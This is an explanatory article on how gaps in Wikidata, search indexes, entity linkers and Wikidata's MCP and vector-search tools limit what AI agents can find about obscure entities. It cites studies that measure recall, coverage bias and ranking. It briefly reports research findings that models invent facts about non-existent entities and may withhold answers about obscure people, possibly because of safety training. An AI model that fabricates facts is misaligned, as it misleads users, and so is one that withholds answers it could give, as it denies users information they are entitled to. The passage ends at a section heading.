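# How gaps in Wikidata, search indexes and entity linkers shape what AI agents know and do

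## Entities, knowledge graphs and how an agent looks things up

An entity is a particular thing that people can name, such as a person, a river, a company or a novel. A knowledge graph is a database of entities joined by labelled relations, such as "Berlin, capital of, Germany". The best-known open example is Wikidata, which volunteers maintain and anyone may copy. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had about 118 million entities in August 2025. In Wikidata, the entry on an entity is called an "item", and each recorded fact about it is called a "statement". An item also has labels, which give the entity's name in each language for which someone has added one.

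Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, absorb many facts from text during training and can state some of them without looking anything up. These stored facts are called model memory. Many assistants now also work as tool-using agents, where the model decides which searches or database calls to make, reads the results and continues. Its tools may include Wikidata, web search, and software that matches names to database entries. Each tool covers some entities well and others badly or not at all. A coverage gap is an entity, a fact or a name in some language that a source lacks, or that a tool built on the source cannot reach. These gaps mostly affect the long tail, the many entities that people rarely mention, search for or document.

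### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant, in English, which university employed Nino Kapanadze, a botanist who worked in Tbilisi in the 1930s. Kapanadze is invented, but the difficulties in answering such a question are common.

The agent begins by writing a query. For a web search engine, this is a string of words. For Wikidata, it can be a request in SPARQL, a query language that retrieves all facts matching a pattern. The pattern may be very short. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) collected every river in Wikidata with a single line that selects each item whose type is "river". Many agents reach both kinds of tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data sources.

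A SPARQL query about a person works best with that person's Wikidata identifier, so the agent must match the name to an item. An entity linker is software that takes a name in context and returns the matching knowledge base entry, or NIL if no entry fits. Shared names make this harder, and they are common among obscure entities. Among rivers with English Wikipedia articles, Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 names that belong to more than one river. Eight rivers on English Wikipedia are named Colorado.

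Next the agent fetches something to read. From a knowledge graph, it gets the item's statements. To read from a collection of text, it uses a search tool, which can return only what is in its search index, the stored collection of pages or entries. Keyword search ranks pages by the words they share with the query, usually with a formula called BM25. A dense retriever turns the query and pages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and returns the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Either way, the agent sees only a short list from the top of the ranking.

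Finally, the model reads the results. It may answer from the retrieved documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or search again. It may also act, for example by drafting a biography or leaving Kapanadze off a list of notable botanists. Mistakes at this stage are of a different kind from earlier ones, because the model has already retrieved the right entry but doesn't use it.

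### Five kinds of gap

Wikidata may have no item for Kapanadze at all. A good linker then returns NIL, and only a new entry will help.

The item may also exist but lack the needed fact, in this case an employer. Missing facts can be common even for well-documented events. Braslavski and colleagues found that 38.9% of the 3,706 natural disasters with both a Wikidata item and an English Wikipedia article had no recorded location. Most of these were hurricanes, which form at sea and cross wide territories. Wrong values are harder to notice than missing ones. In September 2025, Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia gave 156 miles.

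The item may also have no label in the user's language. If Kapanadze's only label is in Georgian script, a search for the Latin spelling can miss it. These gaps can be large. Of the 426,449 river items in Wikidata, about 78% had an English label and under 4% had a Chinese one.

An item can be missing from a search tool's index because developers often build these tools on a convenient part of a source, such as only the entities that have a Wikipedia article. Fewer than one in ten of Wikidata's river items had an English article, so a tool limited to entities with English articles would leave out more than 380,000 rivers.

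The last possibility is that the index contains Kapanadze's entry but the search ranks it too low, and the results show a better-known botanist or three other people called Kapanadze instead. Search systems fail this way more often on rare entities than on famous ones.

All five failures may look the same to a user, as an assistant that found nothing or answered about the wrong person, but they need different fixes. Wikidata's editors can add a missing item, statement or label. If an item is missing from the index, whoever runs the tool has to make a change, while a badly ranked item needs better search.

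### The chain as a product

Because each step depends on those before it, the chance that a lookup succeeds is a product of conditional probabilities. Let E mean that an entry exists, F that it holds the needed fact, N that the name in the query matches a name in the entry, I that the tool's index contains the entry, R that the tool returns it, and U that the model reads and uses it correctly. With the vertical bar standing for "given", the chance is

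P(success) = P(E) × P(F | E) × P(N | E, F) × P(I | E, F, N) × P(R | E, F, N, I) × P(U | E, F, N, I, R).

The values below are invented, to show the arithmetic for a set of obscure people.

| Step | What goes wrong if it fails | Invented value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry exists (E) | No entry | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It holds the fact (F) | Entry without the fact | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The name matches (N) | No name in the user's language | 0.90 | 0.50 |
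| The index contains it (I) | Outside the index | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| The tool returns it (R) | Outranked | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| The model uses it (U) | Found, then passed over | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The agent succeeds only about one time in three, even though no single step looks disastrous. The table also shows that perfect naming, indexing and ranking would raise the overall success rate only to about 0.50, because the remaining losses come mostly from facts that nobody entered.

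The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not assume that the steps are independent. It shows where losses occur but not why. Putting the steps in another order would change the individual factors but not the total. The numbers filled in must all describe the same set of questions, so a ranking score from a test on famous people should not be multiplied by a coverage figure for obscure ones. The product describes only one pass along one route, so an agent that tries a second spelling, consults another source or falls back on memory can be right more often than the product suggests.

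### What a model can recall without tools

That fallback is often good enough for famous entities, so a failed lookup does little harm there, but it is weak for the long tail of obscure ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, traces the weakness to several stages of building a model. Training adjusts the model after each passage of text, so a fact that appears rarely produces few adjustments, and later adjustments from common material tend to overwrite them. Models also handle rare names worse when the software that cuts text into units splits those names into many fragments. Later training for helpfulness and safety can make a model more likely to hedge on obscure questions.

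*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested models by prompting them, without tools, to state everything they could about an entity. It compared the answers with facts drawn from the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Recall is the share of those reference facts that the model produced, and precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference texts support. One experiment grouped 10,000 entities by number of Wikidata statements and tested 200 from each group. About 62% of the entities had fewer than 20 statements, 33% had 20 to 49, and 5% had 50 or more.

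OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled 0.242 of the reference facts in the least documented group, 0.285 in the middle group and 0.387 in the most documented. Its precision varied less, from 0.757 in the lowest group to 0.792 in the highest, so on obscure entities the model mainly left facts out. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download it), had both lower recall (0.264 against 0.362) and lower precision (0.512 against 0.630) in the least documented group than in the most documented. Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout recalled less than a tenth of the facts in every group.

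These figures probably understate the difference between famous and obscure entities. To enter the benchmark, an entity needed at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so the 62% comes from a fairly well-documented sample and is weak evidence about Wikidata as a whole. The test also counts only what a model outputs, which can be less than what it has stored. In a separate set of 100 people, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32. Giordano and Razniewski suspect deliberate abstention, perhaps caused by safety training, more than missing knowledge. People were the weakest of ten subject areas for all three models, so the models may also do poorly on Kapanadze.

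An agent that receives NIL from a lookup and then turns to memory may make up an answer. When the same researchers asked about 100 entities that do not exist, GPT-5.4 produced statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

Larger models recall more of the obscure facts, but newer training methods seem to add little. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models of known size on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose by a roughly equal amount with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. After accounting for size, release date made no detectable difference. Li argues that better methods can compress skills such as reasoning, but that a fact that can't be derived from others, such as a founding year, has to take up space in the model. Even a model with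 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the subfield and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

The idea that lookup should make up for gaps in a model's memory is older than today's agents. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from Wikidata facts, and measured each subject's popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. It tested models of the GPT-3 period with and without one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph. Retrieval helped most on unpopular subjects, while on popular ones it added little and sometimes made answers worse. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model of 2.7 billion parameters with a dense retriever beat a much larger version of GPT-3 without retrieval.

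Mallen and colleagues also concluded that scale barely helped the tail, since accuracy on those 4,000 questions rose only from 15% to 19% across models of very different sizes. But in Li's later account, accuracy on a given tier of obscurity follows an S-shaped curve, staying low until models reach a certain size and then climbing. The models of 2022 may have been on the early, flat part. Current agents can also run several searches and read many pages, so PopQA's particular scores are out of date.

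In its test of GPT-3 with a dense retriever, the single retrieved paragraph contained a correct answer for 42% of questions. Based on the published shares, the model answered correctly about 84% of the time when the paragraph contained an answer and about 10% when it did not. Most errors therefore arose before the model read the paragraph. Retrieval corrected the model's answer on 17% of all questions. On another 10%, it replaced a correct answer from memory with a wrong one, and the paragraph rarely contained the answer in these cases.

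PopQA could not detect missing entries or facts because every question started from a Wikidata statement, so the first two factors in the product were 1 by construction. Other tests excluded obscure entities in other ways. Braslavski and colleagues needed enough text to check the models' answers, so they dropped rivers whose articles Wikipedia's editors had marked as too short, which reduced the pool from 40,914 to 17,783. None of these tests would include a botanist with four Wikidata statements and no Wikipedia article.

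### Popularity has no single measure

Research in this area always uses popularity as a stand-in for how well known an entity is, but different measures of popularity give different results. Page views measure readers' attention, the number of Wikidata statements reflects editors' work, and the number of links in a knowledge graph shows how many facts point to an entity. A model's memory of an entity depends most directly on how often the entity appeared in its training text, which outsiders can seldom check.

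*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares Wikipedia page views with how often entities appear in the training text of OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. The comparison covers 2,000 entities, with mentions counted across 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put entities in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.755. Among the entities with the fewest mentions it fell to 0.10, and for people in that group it was practically zero. The sample took the 200 most and 200 least mentioned entities of each type, and leaving out the middle inflates the overall correlation. Within the bottom group, the counts vary so little that chance has more effect on the order. Still, page views are a poor way to tell which of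 two rarely mentioned people is mentioned less.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares an entity's page views with the probability that a model assigns to the entity's name. Across 22 models, the mean rank correlation was 0.70, with a range of 0.51 to 0.85. Page views are therefore a fair guide to which entities appear often in a model's training data, though a better one for some models than for others.

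*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found weaker agreement among three measures of popularity for 35,868 entities: links in a graph of facts checked against Wikidata, mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and page views. The rank correlations were between 0.24 and 0.35. For example, ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 incoming links in the graph but appeared only once in the sampled text.

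Popularity rankings also vary by language. Braslavski and colleagues found that English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for car models but only 0.16 for natural disasters. A flood that Chinese readers look up often may count as obscure in a test built on English page views. They concluded that popularity measures are "not interchangeable", so a study's results on "rare entities" hold for rarity as that study measured it.

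Robertson and colleagues tried to work around the problem by combining seven statistics, including page views, statements, references and article length. They fitted the weights to the performance of 34 models and added an estimate of how hard each requested fact was. The resulting difficulty score had a rank correlation of −0.40 with models' actual scores, a moderate relationship that leaves much of the variation between questions unexplained.

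## Which people and languages Wikidata leaves out

Tests that start from existing entries cannot show how often Wikidata lacks the entry, fact or name that a lookup needs. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, tried to directly measure gaps in Wikidata's coverage of people.

### What Kronk counted

On 6 August 2026, Kronk used QLever, a fast engine for SPARQL queries, to download Wikidata records on 6,505,428 people, including their names and descriptions in many languages and their links to Wikipedia. Kronk then divided each group's share of these records by its share of a reference population, the baseline, to get a disparity ratio. A ratio of 1 is parity, and Kronk flagged ratios below 0.5 or above 2.0 as severe.

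In the table, the second column shows how many people have the fact at all. The third describes only the values that editors entered.

| Fact | People whose entry states it | Make-up of the stated values | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80.28% | 28.71% women | 50% |
| Citizenship | 38.26% | about 53% Western European or North American | 14% |
| Birthplace that Kronk could classify | 28.33% | 2.48% rural | 27.4% |
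| Ethnic group | 1.20% | largest group African American, 22.4% | none |
| Sexual orientation | 0.23% | 75.5% not heterosexual | about 12% |

Women's share is 28.71% against a 50% baseline, a ratio of 0.57, which Kronk calls moderate under-representation. Their share ranges from 11.2% of physicists to 81.4% of nurses. Citizenship is more lopsided. Norway has less than a thousandth of the world's people but 3.39% of the citizenship statements, while Indonesia's 4.07% is close to its share of world population.

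Kronk also ran chi-square tests, which check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. With millions of records, almost any difference will count as significant, so these tests add little to the ratios. The 0.04 percentage-point margin of error on women's share can mislead because it covers random variation but not the 19.7% of people with no stated gender. Women would make up 23.0% of the entries if all of those people were men, and 42.8% if all were women.

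### Missing at random and missing systematically

How much those blanks distort the data depends on why the facts are missing. Kronk used the statistician Donald Rubin's standard classification of missing data. M means that a fact is missing from an entry, Y is the true value of that fact, and X is everything the entry records.

Facts are missing completely at random when P(M | X, Y) = P(M), for example when an import program fails on every hundredth record. The recorded values are then a fair sample of all values.

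Facts are "missing at random" when P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X), where M is whether a fact is missing, Y is its value and X is the other recorded facts. The term is confusing because the gaps do follow a pattern, though other recorded facts account for it. For example, editors might enter employers less often for people with few Wikipedia articles. Comparing people with the same number of articles would then remove the distortion.

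Facts are "missing not at random" when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even among people whose recorded facts are the same. Kapanadze's employer might be missing because it was a small institute that no reference work mentions. In that case, we can't infer the unrecorded employers from the recorded ones.

Kronk applied Little's test, which checks whether gaps could be completely random, and rejected that explanation for every fact in the table and for occupation and languages spoken. Kronk then ran regressions on 200,000 randomly chosen people to see whether recorded facts, such as gender, birth after 1900 and the number of Wikipedia links, predicted the gaps. Kronk concluded that ethnic group and sexual orientation were probably missing not at random and the other five facts probably missing at random, but acknowledges that the regressions cannot settle this without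 the missing values.

Sexual orientation is the clearest case. Only 15,240 entries state a person's orientation, and three-quarters of those people are not heterosexual, compared with about 12% in the Ipsos surveys that Kronk used as a baseline. Editors apparently record orientation mainly when it differs from what readers would assume. An agent that queried Wikidata for the proportion of gay writers would therefore get a meaningless number.

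The classification covers gaps within entries, so it doesn't apply to people who have no entry. It matters for experiments that test question answering by deleting facts from a knowledge graph, because random deletion produces a pattern of missing facts that Kronk did not find in Wikidata.

### Problems in the audit's own data

Kronk's download, which contained 6.5 million people, was probably missing some of the people in Wikidata. A query in UMBC's 2022 course slides, *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, returned about 10.3 million, though it could have counted some people more than once. *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) provides stronger evidence. It found 2,513,518 people whose entries stated citizenship, gender, occupation and date of birth in a copy of Wikidata from October 2019. Almost seven years later, Kronk found only 2,489,203 people with a citizenship, without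 requiring the other three facts. Wikidata grew in the meantime, so a complete download would probably have contained more.

A possible cause is that the query skipped people without an English label. Kronk reports an English label for 100% of people, although about a fifth of Wikidata's rivers lack one. If the query did skip people without one, it left out those an English-speaking agent is most likely to miss, including anyone who, like Kapanadze, has only a Georgian label.

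Another oddity in the citizenship data is that the 2.49 million people have 5,178,210 citizenship statements, or about 2.1 each. Some people do have several citizenships, especially if they lived through the end of one state and the founding of another, but an average above two looks too high. Perhaps the query returned one row for each combination of facts, so that a person with two occupations appeared twice with the same citizenship. The 53% would then give extra weight to people with long entries.

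Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Kronk's abstract gives the coverage of non-English descriptions as 18.2% of items, but the results section gives 44.5% for German and 39.2% for French, and lists 18.2% as the share of people with a Hindi label. Kronk's ratio for Western Europe and North America is 5.50, although 53 divided by 14 is about 3.8. Errors of this size could hardly close the citizenship gap, but they make the exact ratios unreliable.

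### Compared with whom?

Even with a perfect count, today's world population is a poor benchmark for a database of notable people, many of whom died long ago. The share of women depends strongly on when the people lived. TexLibris, a blog of the University of Texas Libraries, reports that 23% of biographies of people born in 1963 are about women, compared with 29% for those born in 1983. A database with many entries from earlier centuries will be far from 50% women even if its editors choose fairly among the people their sources describe.

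A historical baseline would have the opposite effect for rural birthplaces. Most people in the past lived in the countryside, so the true gap may be wider than Kronk's figures suggest. But Kronk classified places by matching their coordinates to a modern map, which counts a village as urban if a city has since absorbed it. Kronk could not classify the birthplaces of another 508,270 people, often because the places lacked coordinates, and small villages seem the most likely to lack them. If all of these birthplaces were rural, the rural share would rise from 2.5% to 23.6%, so this result is much less secure than it looks.

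Zhang and Terveen used a narrower baseline, comparing the gender balance within professions among 141,562 US citizens born since 1950 with US labour statistics. As a measure of who counts as notable, they also used lists of award winners from professional societies for chemists, psychologists, sociologists, computer scientists and economists. Within these five fields, Wikidata was no more biased than the outside world, and entries on women were about as good as entries on men. But Wikidata's most common professions included male-dominated ones such as American football and baseball. Editors can therefore widen the gender gap by covering male-dominated fields more fully, even if they treat men and women alike within each field. The result for these five academic professions may not extend to farmers or musicians, because the five are a small and unusual part of working life.

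Wikidata can also be compared with reference books. Slides from the 2026 meeting of Wikimania, the annual Wikimedia conference, give figures of 11.2% to 11.8%, apparently for women's share of entries, across 78 to 101 biographical dictionaries and databases. Wikidata does rather well by that comparison, but reference books have also historically left women out, so matching them would be a low standard.

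An agent's success depends on whether Wikidata includes the people its users ask about. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Abián and colleagues that compared Wikidata's content with readers' information needs. The study found that the gap in coverage between countries was larger than those needs would explain, whereas the gender gap seemed to reflect society and the available sources.

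### How researchers measure gaps

Ripoll and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata and found no common method. Many papers used simple counts, such as edits, page views or the size of an entry in bytes. These are easy to collect but ambiguous, because an entry that nobody has edited for years may be neglected or finished. Other papers compared groups within Wikidata, and one found that Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and their artworks nine times as many as artworks by non-Western artists.

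Recoin, a tool for Wikidata editors, scores an entry's completeness by comparing it with similar entries. It takes the properties the entry lacks, picks the five that are most common among the similar entries, and subtracts their average frequency from one. A missing employer lowers the score a lot if most similar entries list one, but barely affects it if hardly any do. Ripoll and colleagues warn that badly chosen comparisons can entrench gaps in this way.

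Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, measure how richly Wikidata describes entities relative to a chosen group, such as all writers. They score each entry on six dimensions: how specific its facts are, how much detail qualifies them, how well it is referenced, how many other items link to it, how many outside databases list it, and how many languages it covers. To measure specificity, they score each value v of a property p as

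ρ(p) × −log₂(N(p,v) / N(p)),

where N(p) is the number of times the property appears in the group, N(p,v) is the number of entries with that value, and ρ(p) is N(p) divided by the size of the group. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 writers have one recorded university each, and 125 of them attended the same one. That value scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A value that everyone shares scores zero, since it does nothing to tell one writer from another. An entry's specificity is the average score of its values, adjusted upwards for entries with more facts.

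Their comparison of writers found 1,822 Nigerians and 12,645 Britons, although Nigeria has more than three times as many people. When the researchers grouped entries by their six scores, 80% of the Nigerian men and 66% of the Nigerian women fell into the poorest group, compared with about a third of British writers of either gender. Only 1% of the Nigerians had rich entries, against 15% of British women and 24% of British men. Among oil paintings, 48% of the Brazilian works and none of the French ones were in the poorest group, but the Brazilian paintings scored higher on language coverage.

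All these methods start from existing entries, so finding people with no entry requires an outside list. Two German datasets show how much the results depend on whom the list covers. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) covers 4,325 parliamentary speakers. Their basic facts, such as birth date, party and offices, were about 98 to 100% complete, but only about 24% had a recorded education. *Speaker Mining* (2026), which covers people in German public broadcasts, found no Wikidata link for 37.7% of them. Some of these people may have an entry that the matching step missed, so the share with no entry is probably somewhat lower. Those without a link were disproportionately women, private citizens, and recent or regional public figures.

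### Names in other languages

Kronk also counted how many people had a label in each language and how many had a description, the short phrase that helps tell apart people who share a name.

| Language | People with a label | People with a description |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 88.1% |
| German | 68.2% | 44.5% |
| French | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 41.5% | 19.8% |
| Hindi | 18.2% | 8.4% |
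| Swahili | 5.1% | 1.8% |

The harm from a missing label depends on the script. A missing German label may not matter, because a German user will often spell a person's name just as the English label does. A name typed in Chinese or Hindi characters has nothing to match if the label in that language is missing. Descriptions matter most for common names, because without them an agent has less information for choosing among several people.

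Coverage was already weak in 2023. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2023) covered entities of all kinds whose Wikipedia pages had at least 100 views over the previous year. In the less-viewed half of these entities, fewer than 15% had a Japanese name, and fewer than 15% had a Chinese name. German, Spanish and French names were often missing too, even for the 10% with the most views.

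Kronk's figure of 41.5% for Chinese labels does not prove that coverage has improved, because it covers only people, at every level of popularity, and the download may have left out those without an English label. Braslavski and colleagues found that under 4% of Wikidata's rivers had a Chinese label, which suggests that coverage of obscure places, at least, remains low.

Wikidata also contains wrong names. Conia and colleagues had people check the names of 1,000 popular entities in each of ten languages. They judged about 20% of the existing names incorrect and found that about 40% of valid names were missing. They counted about 10% of the English names as wrong, compared with 32% of the Chinese ones. One entry misspelled the footballer Olivier Giroud's first name as "Oliver" in Spanish. All the entities tested were among the most viewed 10% in their language, so error rates for obscure ones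 may be higher.

### Where the gaps come from

Nwachukwu and colleagues separate three causes of thin entries: too little attention from editors, too few sources, and Wikidata categories that fit the subject badly. Their scores don't show which cause is responsible, but other evidence helps identify it.

The first filter on people is Wikidata's inclusion rules, which Zhang and Terveen read as requiring that a person can be described with "serious and publicly available references". A botanist whom no published work mentions fails this test, however important the botanist's research was. Societies that published fewer biographical dictionaries, or whose archives are not public, therefore start at a disadvantage that even a fair-minded editor cannot remove. Contributors also leave some facts out on purpose, out of caution about privacy. *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing* advises them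 to think carefully before recording the gender of living people, because others may reuse the information in unexpected ways.

Ripoll and colleagues found that few editors work across the whole of Wikidata and that most follow their own interests. There is little evidence on who these editors are, but surveys of the overlapping Wikipedia community find mostly young, well-educated Western men. According to figures cited by Conia and colleagues, English is the primary language of 52% of Wikipedia editors and German of 18%. Editors also tend to write in their own language, so someone who improves an English description may leave the descriptions in other languages out of date.

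Individual taste explains only part of this, because automated accounts, or bots, make most edits, as Farda-Sarbas (2024) found in a dissertation on Wikidata. A bot can copy thousands of records from an outside database at once. Such imports probably explain much of why the German parliamentary entries are so complete, since nearly all of them carry identifiers from library catalogues. Norway's large share of citizenship statements may have a similar origin. A country with a well-kept public database can gain more entries from one import than volunteers could write by hand in years.

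However, imports do not always add people. Saletti, Consonni and colleagues (2026) report in *DIVINWD* that more than 45 million of Wikidata's 117 million items are scholarly publications. Only about 1.4 million of these met the researchers' conditions, chiefly that every author have their own item instead of a name stored as plain text. An agent could therefore find a scientist's papers in Wikidata but no entry for the scientist. Among the authors who did have entries, Europeans were the largest group. The researchers suggest that the source databases may hold better data on European scientists, but the evidence is weak because software guessed most authors' nationalities from their names.

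The number of publications in their data peaks in 2020 and then drops sharply, because Wikidata's community paused large scholarly imports as its servers neared their limits. By 2025 the query service held more than 16 billion facts and was growing by about a billion a year. An editor writing in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, complained that Wikidata had turned away users and projects for ten years while its future capacity remained uncertain. Large imports are the fastest way to add people missing from Wikidata, but they also use its limited server capacity.

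## What an agent can reach through Wikidata's official tools

An agent accesses Wikidata only through its tools, so it can miss an entry that exists. Since October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German non-profit that develops Wikidata's software, has run an official Model Context Protocol server that gives AI models access to Wikidata. Saadé (2025), who manages the project, presented the server at WikidataCon as a way to reduce two common errors, making up Wikidata identifiers and wrongly guessing how Wikidata organises its facts. Both errors matter because Wikidata identifies its items and properties (kinds of fact, such as "employer") by number, and a SPARQL query with the wrong number can run without error but answer a different question.

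### The six tools

Wikidata's *MCP* page lists six tools.

| Tool | What it returns | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Item search | Items that fit a query in ordinary language | Searches in English unless told otherwise |
| Property search | Properties that fit a query | Searches in English unless told otherwise |
| Statement lookup | All the direct statements of one item | Leaves out qualifiers, references and deprecated values |
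| Statement detail | One property's values for one item, in full | Covers one property per call |
| Class hierarchy | An item's types and the broader types above them | Climbs five levels by default |
| SPARQL | Rows that match a query | Returns ten rows by default |

The developers intend agents to search first, then inspect what they find, and write SPARQL queries last. In February 2026 they reworded the tools' descriptions to discourage models from running SPARQL queries before exploring.

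The restriction on statement lookup means that an agent needs an extra call, but it can still get all the data. Qualifiers are details attached to a statement, such as the years in which someone held a job. If Kapanadze worked at two institutes, statement lookup returns both names without the years, and the agent needs the statement detail tool to learn which job was in the 1930s. The lookup tool originally included qualifiers, according to an early description of the server, PyPI's *Wikidata MCP*.

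The ten-row default can do more harm. Suppose 60 botanists in Wikidata match a query about Tbilisi. Unless the query sorts them, their order is arbitrary, and Kapanadze has about a one in six chance of being among the ten the agent sees. The agent can ask for more rows or count the matches first, but it will do so only if it suspects the list is incomplete.

The class hierarchy tool helps agents notice when a search returns the wrong kind of item. *SAGA*, an agent for writing Wikidata queries, automates a similar check. In one example (*SAGA*, 2026), a search for "Karakoram" returned the item for a map template instead of the mountain range. The agent compared the item's type with the types that each property normally describes, found that "highest point" did not fit a template, and searched again. A rival agent without the check used the template. The check works only if editors have recorded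 a type under the property "instance of". If Kapanadze's entry lacked the type "human", any search or query restricted to humans would miss it.

### From an item to a vector

Item search combines keyword search with a dense retriever that runs on the Wikidata Vector Database. Wikidata's *Vector Database* page describes how the project turns items into embeddings, or vectors.

The software first writes the item out as text. For the novelist Douglas Adams, the text starts with his name, description and aliases, then lists statements such as his occupations and place of birth. Wikidata stores his birthplace, Cambridge, as a number, so the software has to look up the label of every connected item.

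It then cuts long texts into chunks. Each chunk contains some of the statements but repeats the label, description, aliases and type, so that a chunk about awards still shows whose awards they are. In the Stack Overflow podcast episode *Even GenAI uses Wikipedia as a source*, Saadé put the limit at about 1,024 tokens per chunk and perhaps four chunks per item.

Finally, an embedding model from Jina AI turns each chunk into a vector of 512 numbers. Properties go through the same process but get two vectors per language, one from their description and one from examples of their use.

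The text records that an entry has an external identifier, such as a library catalogue number, but omits the value because an embedding model cannot extract meaning from it. An imported entry that consists mostly of such identifiers therefore gives the model very little information.

### Which items have vectors

According to Wikidata's documentation, the vector database covers about 30 million items, all with at least one Wikipedia article in some language. Saadé added that an item also needs a label or a description. A more recent Wikimedia Phabricator request, *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, gives about 23 million items under the same Wikipedia rule. The request came from a user of the data, not one of the developers, and does not explain the difference. By these figures, about a fifth to a quarter of Wikidata's 119 million items have vectors.

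Saadé said the rule was adopted because the team was still testing and wanted to focus on general knowledge, and because many of the excluded items are about scientific articles. Including them would have made the database much larger. But scientific articles account for only about half of the exclusions. Wikidata has roughly 77 million items that are not scholarly publications. Even if all the items with vectors are among them, 47 to 54 million of them have no vector, including every person who, like Kapanadze, has an entry but no Wikipedia article.

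The database's documentation still dates the underlying copy of Wikidata to September 2024, but according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the project released vectors from a May 2026 copy on 17 July 2026. If the live search uses the new vectors, it can find people whose Wikipedia articles appeared between the two copies. Statement lookup doesn't have this delay because it reads Wikidata through its ordinary interface.

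Language coverage has grown more slowly than Wikimedia Deutschland announced. At launch, the database had vectors in English, French and Arabic. In *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), Wikimedia Deutschland promised Spanish and Mandarin by the end of 2025. German followed in February 2026. The guide to the search software, Wikimedia Deutschland's *WikidataSearch*, lists only English, French, Arabic and German.

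Many items probably lack vectors even in some of the four languages. The published dataset has 44 million rows for about 23 million items. If it covers all four languages and each row holds one vector, the average item has fewer than two vectors, and some of those are extra chunks in the same language. More than half of the possible item-language pairs would then have no vector.

These limits also affect tools that others build on the database. For example, *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that fetches Wikidata background knowledge from the database to help decide whether two records refer to the same thing.

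### Merging keyword and vector results

For each query, the software also runs a keyword search on Wikidata itself. It removes common words such as "the" and accepts items that match any of the remaining words. Until January 2026, the server offered keyword search and vector search as separate tools, and the agent chose between them. The developers then merged the two tools, so every item search now produces a single ranking.

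To combine the lists, the software uses reciprocal rank fusion. The formula for an item d is

score(d) = sum over all lists of 1 / (k + rank of d in that list),

where k is a constant, typically 60, and a list that does not contain d adds nothing. The method ignores the original scores because they measure different things. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, gives the example of a BM25 score of 12.4 and a vector similarity of 0.87, which nobody can sensibly compare, whereas first place means the same in both lists.

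The table works through an invented search for "Nino Kapanadze botanist". It assumes that the software keeps keyword results that have no vector.

| Item | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nino Kapanadze, footballer, with an article | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| Elene Lomidze, botanist, with an article | 9 | 1 | 1/69 + 1/61 = 0.0309 |
| Nino Kapanadze, botanist, without an article | 1 | none | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
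| A botanical institute, with an article | none | 2 | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The right person ranks first on the keyword list but third overall. An item that appears on only one list scores at most 1/61, or 0.0164, while an item ranked fiftieth on both lists scores 2/110, or 0.0182. If each list has at most 50 entries, every item on both lists will therefore outrank every item on only one.

The disadvantage can be larger when the user writes in a language without its own vectors, such as Georgian. The software then translates the query into English, which may garble a name, and searches the vectors of all four languages. Each language adds a list, so an item that came first in all four and in the keyword search would score 5/61, or 0.082, five times the highest score Kapanadze could get.

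Items without vectors may not get even this far. According to the documentation, the software matches keyword results against the vector database and gives them similarity scores "so that they can be ranked alongside vector-search results", but the documentation does not cover results that have no vector to match. The software might drop such an item, keep it at its keyword rank as in the table, or put it at the bottom of the keyword list, where it would score only 0.0091 in fiftieth place.

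The search results show whether each item came from the vector search, the keyword search or both. A keyword-only result shows that an item can be returned without the vector search finding it, but the item may still have a vector that ranked too low. Searching for the exact name of a person who has an item but no Wikipedia article would better test whether items without vectors can be returned. When the vector search is down, the server uses keyword search alone, which treats items with and without vectors equally.

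As an optional last step, a second model, the reranker, reads the text of the top results and reorders them by how well they fit the query. For Kapanadze, it might move the botanist above the footballer if the botanist were still in the list. But it is off by default in the search interface because it makes searches slower.

### The split of the query service

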